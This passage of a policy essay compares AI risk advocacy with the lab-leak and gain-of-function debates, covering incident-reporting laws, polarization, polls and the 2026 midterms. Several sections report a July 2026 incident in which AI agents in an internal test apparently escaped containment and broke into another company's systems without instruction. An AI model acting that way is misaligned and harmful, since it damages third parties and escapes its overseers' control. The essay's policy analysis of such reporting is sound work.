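Both laws require an incident report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Neither state will release the reports in response to public records requests. California's legislature is due to receive its first annual report on incidents in January 2027, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. New York will produce anonymised annual reports from 2028.

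New York partly meets Borelli's request on internal systems. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree another schedule. California has a similar arrangement. SB 53 does not require the outside audits that SB 1047 would have introduced. Neither state's reporting rules let officials control the pace of development.

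*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. In July the government had little to check. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause. OpenAI then let in outside investigators, though it had no duty to. But it limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an incident in May, involving a German website, that the company had not made public.

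Voluntary disclosure also penalises the company that discloses most, because, as Arnold and Llerena warn, firms that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July incident, alleging that inadequate safeguards had led to it (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The suit may be justified, but a competitor could conclude that saying less is safer. A reporting duty for every developer would reduce that temptation.

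In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would probably have covered the July incident, but it follows that incident so closely that it could miss other kinds of failure.

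Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, or show that safety measures failed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) similarly counts near misses as incidents. Broad definitions would produce many minor reports, so Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit the less urgent ones periodically and in aggregate.

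Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration's framework for advanced models contained no process for public incident reports. The White House was also keeping the framework confidential. It had shown companies the final version at a meeting but had not let them copy it, so they were working partly from memory. The European Union's AI Act does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

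### Where the comparison breaks down

David Manheim's forum post *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* sets out three pairs of differences:

| | Biological risk | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| What is exposed | Mainly the bodies of hosts, which change slowly and which scientists increasingly understand | Computer systems, infrastructure, the economy and political institutions, as well as bodies |
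| Ways to limit harm | Established public health systems, decades of work on laboratory accidents and a treaty against biological weapons | Mostly theoretical measures and a small field of specialists |
| Standards | Mandatory disease reporting to known authorities and clear, though sometimes ignored, safety rules | No agreed rules on what to report and no body to receive reports |

Part of the last row is out of date because some authorities now receive AI incident reports under state and European laws. Commenters also pointed out that pathogens can attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists would be unlikely to call their field well understood.

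One commenter raised a more basic objection, that an analogy is good or bad only for making a particular point. Manheim partly agrees. He accepts the specific claim that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against something that grows exponentially, but rejects the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens.

By that standard, the case for incident reporting holds because it depends on two features that the fields share. Developers know far more than the public about what goes wrong, and smaller failures can give warning of larger ones. The phrase "AI lab leak" is less useful because it could mean either a system acting outside its test environment or the theft of the model, which call for different responses. It also carries an unresolved accusation about Wuhan.

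Governments also have less financial leverage over AI than over virology. Federal agencies pay for much of American virology, so the White House could halt projects within weeks by withholding grants. Private investors and customers finance the leading AI companies, so a similar funding ban would barely slow them. Even in virology, the July 2026 policy did not restrict most privately funded work.

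AI companies are therefore less likely than virologists to lose their position suddenly, which makes Mills's warning weaker for them but more pressing for their critics. Advocates who want binding limits on private AI development will usually need new laws, which a sympathetic official who controls a grants budget cannot enact.

### Stating a risk claim honestly

The July incident can serve as an example of how an advocate might make a claim in public. With false certainty, it could read:

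> OpenAI's rogue AI has already escaped from the lab. This proves that the companies cannot control what they are building, and the next escape will be a catastrophe.

With its evidence and doubt shown, the same concern could read:

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had escaped containment and broken into another company's systems without being told to. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, so the incident is weaker evidence about the products it sells. Nobody was physically hurt, and one event is not enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, which suggests that the problem is not confined to one company. The outside investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so we still know too little about why they failed. Companies should have to report such events, including those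 that happen before a model's release.

The first version starts with a real event but draws two conclusions that the event cannot support. "Proximal Origin" made a similar leap in its sentence about every laboratory scenario. An opponent can rebut the AI claim with a single incident that ended harmlessly, and may then persuade people that the original failure was unimportant too.

The second version is longer and would make a poor headline, but readers can check each part of it and see what would change the assessment. The July failure would be less worrying if evidence showed that it came from one badly configured test, and more worrying if well-secured tests failed repeatedly. Asking for mandatory reports is reasonable in either case, because without them the public may never learn which explanation is right.

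## Can AI risk advocates avoid capture by one party?

Careful wording does not stop a party from adopting a claim as its own. In 2020, David Relman and Nikolai Petrovsky both treated a natural and a laboratory origin as possible, but right-wing outlets were still among the first to contact them. The same year, ARCHES, a research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, warned that AI risk could become politicized too.

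### How an issue becomes partisan

Few people have a settled view on a new technical question, so many adopt the view of politicians they trust. A prominent politician who takes a side also gives opponents a reason to take the other. Trump's remarks about a Chinese laboratory in the spring of 2020 encouraged his supporters to believe the lab-leak theory and his opponents to dismiss it. A politician's loud support can therefore harm a cause by leading the other party to reject it for that reason alone.

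New issues also tend to split people along existing political lines. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that American partisans who have polarized did so across whole areas of policy rather than on single issues. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects AI to "sort into partisan politics the same way trade and immigration did". If so, much depends on which existing dispute AI becomes attached to.

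Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that advocates have some influence over whether one party captures their issue. They studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 and identified four things that can set off a partisan reaction: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who speaks for and against, and which policy area the issue lands in. Each area, such as criminal justice or education, has its own interest groups and habitual arguments. They call choosing the most favourable area "subsystem shopping", which differs from the older idea of venue shopping, or choosing the institution that will decide.

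A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 drew answers from 129 of them, in 44 states. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. The parties disagreed more about remedies. While 67 per cent of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, only 38 per cent of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred lighter oversight.

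Four case studies followed bills through committee. One covered a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill began as a measure against racial bias, but opponents denied that such bias existed. The Republican sponsor then focused on the public's right to see how the software worked, dropped the requirement that it be free of bias, and won unanimous support. The bail industry, which such software threatens, had helped draft the bill.

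In 2021, Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing on a straight party-line vote. Civil rights and consumer groups had testified on one side and insurers on the other. A year later, the state's bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing attracted Republican votes. Six academics supported that bill, whereas no academics had appeared at the insurance hearings. This does not prove that the academics made the difference, because the second bill also differed in regulating government rather than private business.

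This evidence is limited. About 2 per cent of the legislators replied, all four bills passed, and none concerned catastrophic risk. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party accepts a weak rule as a first step and the other accepts it to prevent a stronger one. Illinois fits that description. Both parties backed a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, but some Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that made companies report applicants' race.

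The AI safety laws in California and New York mostly require disclosure, and these cases suggest that disclosure rules are the easiest to agree on. The reception of these laws therefore doesn't show that mandatory testing or licensing would be received the same way.

### How far AI opinion divides by party

Polls in 2026 found that majorities in both parties were cautious about AI, Democrats more so than Republicans. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* provides the third set of figures, and The Brighter Side of News' *Americans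 are increasingly concerned about AI* gives the party breakdown.

| Pollster | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| AI Policy Institute | Government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |

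Some of the partisan gap may reflect opinions of Trump, since Democrats asked whether the government has done too little are also judging a Republican administration. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. The gap could narrow or even reverse under a Democratic president, though no poll can test that yet.

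The parties differ more over what they would give up for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports AP-NORC data showing that Republicans were also more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to stress environmental harm. Trump has cited China as a reason to oppose a slowdown, which gives his supporters a cue.

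Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published the same month, found a significant Democratic advantage. Rasmussen polled voters, whereas AP-NORC polled all adults, which may explain part of the difference.

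Experts disagree about AI risk mainly over forecasts and causes rather than values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed chiefly on questions such as how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can in principle change such beliefs. However, podcast guests are not typical voters, and a voter who takes a position from a party may never consider the forecasts.

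### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and pollsters gave very different accounts of how much AI mattered. Brent Buchanan of the Republican firm Cygnal said AI came last among the factors driving votes, at 1 per cent (Adam Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Newsweek, 2026). Yet 56 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage, *The AI factions*, 2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also reported that a majority considered data centres a top issue.

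The most likely explanation is that voters were asked about AI separately, so someone who voted mainly because of prices could still rate it as a major factor. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Data centres provoked the most anger. Their opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits that anger with helping Democrats in key races.

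Politicians are more divided on data centres than the public is. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Newsweek also counted 13 AI boosters among 15 defeated House Republicans, but this means little without the same count for Republicans who kept their seats.

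Party cues have the most room to change voters' opinions when party leaders are split and voters are not yet. Republican politicians may move towards their voters, or the voters may follow their politicians. If voters follow, data centres seem the most likely issue to turn concern about AI into a Democratic cause.

The industry has tried not to depend on either party. Leading the Future, a network funded by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, ran one political fund for Democrats and another for Republicans. It still did poorly in the election. By Gage's count, funds on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, while those that want more safety or tighter limits on the companies spent $44.4 million.

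Hashim expects a strong federal law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats could not pass it alone, even after what he calls, by some measures, the party's best result since Watergate. By his count, 56 Democratic senators would still need four Republicans to join them, and Trump would have to sign the bill.

### Four ways to respond

The most cautious advice is to take only the positions that the core aim requires. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a forum essay, imagines an astronomer who warns of an approaching asteroid and tweets about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to wonder whether the asteroid was real. Advocates have to argue about treaties and the control of computing power, but sharing opinions on immigration or the Middle East drives listeners away and gains them nothing. The essay recommends that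 safety organisations cultivate champions in both parties and avoid endorsements, except perhaps on AI safety itself.

The essay cites climate change as a warning. Industries threatened by climate policy spent decades presenting it as a left-wing cause, and campaigners made this easier by taking up many other left-wing causes. But industries with that much to lose would probably have attacked campaigners who kept to climate change as well. Advocates give up little by staying silent on unrelated subjects, and doing so removes an easy line of attack, but it won't make companies welcome regulation that would bind them.

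One commenter objected that courting the right at all was a mistake. The commenter argued that safety-minded people who had kept their distance from the left went to work for AI companies when they should have opposed them from outside. In another reply, a commenter named Republicans who have voiced concern about AI, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis. Joe Borelli has also called for mandatory incident reports, so there are potential allies on the right.

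Advocates can also present themselves as experts on AI rather than as campaigners or influencers, whose followers want opinions on everything. Someone known for expertise on AI is likely to have listeners from both parties, and one post about an unrelated controversy can lose half of them and give opponents something to quote for years. An expert can answer that a question lies outside their field, and politicians tend to respect this.

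Critics of this advice say that supposedly neutral experts have lost public trust, and that audiences guess their politics anyway. One episode from the pandemic supports both sides. In 2020 some health experts endorsed mass protests against racism while other gatherings were restricted. One can blame them for straying from their subject, or for presenting a moral judgement as a medical one. The second criticism fits the virology dispute better, because how much risk to accept was never a purely technical question. An AI expert can give a probability of disaster and then say openly that calling that risk intolerable is a value judgement.

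State legislators were willing to listen to experts, at least in 2021. Both parties ranked academics second on average among seven groups worth listening to about AI's ethical and social implications.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite, that the movement should join forces with people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children or data centres. A march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues that Congress will act on AI in any case, and that organised constituencies will shape what it does while a movement without one is left out.

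Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a coalition would drop existential risk as soon as bargaining began. He thinks the safety community's main assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could lose both. The midterms partly support his worry, because a town can block a data centre without making anyone test a model.

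The polls suggest that some alliances are less likely than others to tie advocates to one party. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans differed little on either question. They are divided on environmental harm, and may be on surveillance. In the legislators' survey, 51 per cent of Democrats but 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. An advocate who wants a broad coalition without a party label would do better to start with jobs.

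The last option is to accept polarization and try to win with one party's support. Climate policy is the best argument for it. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate investment up to then, without a single Republican vote. If they had waited for agreement, they might have got nothing. Advocates who expect dangerous AI within a few years have even less reason to wait.

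But in July 2025 Trump signed a law that ended or shortened many of the act's clean-energy tax credits. Democrats had also passed the act through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and most safety rules would not qualify for it because they have little effect on federal spending or revenue. The climate example therefore shows that one party can spend money on a cause, but it is weaker evidence that one party can regulate an industry and make the rules last.

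### Virus research as a practice run

Some people concerned about AI took part in the virus debate long before it was partisan. They signed the Cambridge Working Group's 2014 statement, which called for curtailing the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks were objectively assessed. The federal funding pause followed three months later, but that year's laboratory accidents had also alarmed officials, so it is hard to say how much the statement contributed.

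The wider community showed less interest. LessWrong, a forum where people did much of their early thinking about AI risk, had so little discussion of gain-of-function research that a user later asked why. There were a few signatures but no campaign, and no large group of people cared about the subject when the pandemic began.

Members of the community have since proposed seeking a ban on gain-of-function research as practice for banning dangerous AI. The idea is attractive because relatively few laboratories do the riskiest work, the government pays for much of it, and no industry as wealthy as the AI industry defends it. Advocates would gain experience and contacts if they won, and even a loss would teach them something important about their chances with AI.

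The same features make the campaign a poor rehearsal for an AI ban, which would have to overcome private money and competition with China. The campaign would also give advocates a second cause, one that has been partisan since 2020. They would risk being seen as joining the fight over Anthony Fauci, and would antagonise biologists whose help they need on biological risks from AI.

The July 2026 funding ban has made the idea partly obsolete, but the ban came out of party conflict, so advocates can learn little from it about whether patient persuasion could have worked.

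According to advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and calculation, careless wording in the virus debate alienates virologists. The term "gain-of-function" also covers harmless work, so a demand to ban all of it sounds like an attack on the whole field, including virologists who share the advocates' concern. Naming the experiments at issue, such as those that help a lethal virus spread between mammals, is more accurate and less insulting. By the same logic, an advocate who wants limits on the most capable AI models should not call for stopping "AI research".

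### What winning through one party costs

Executive Order 14292, the American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, is the closest available test of what happens when advocates accept polarization. It was faster and more forceful than years of expert-led reform, but much less precise, as the suspension of tuberculosis studies showed. Even Marc Lipsitch, who had long advocated tighter rules, had doubts about the final policy.

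Losing experts' goodwill could weaken the policy, which relies on scientists to declare when their own work might be dangerous. Scientists who see a rule as hostile have less reason to report a doubtful case, although this is an inference and nobody has measured the effect. AI regulation would depend on insiders even more, because outsiders often cannot see what a company's unreleased models do.

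The ban is also easy to reverse, though one case cannot show that every one-party victory turns out this way. Allying with one party looks worse for AI risk advocates, because a president cannot halt privately funded work by withholding grants. Advocates who did so could make the other party hostile and still need its votes.

At the state level, Democrats hold enough power in California and New York to pass AI laws without Republican help, and they have done so. Those laws have taken effect or soon will, while Congress is still debating. But Leading the Future wants a single national law that would override them, and the terms of any such law will depend on votes from both parties.
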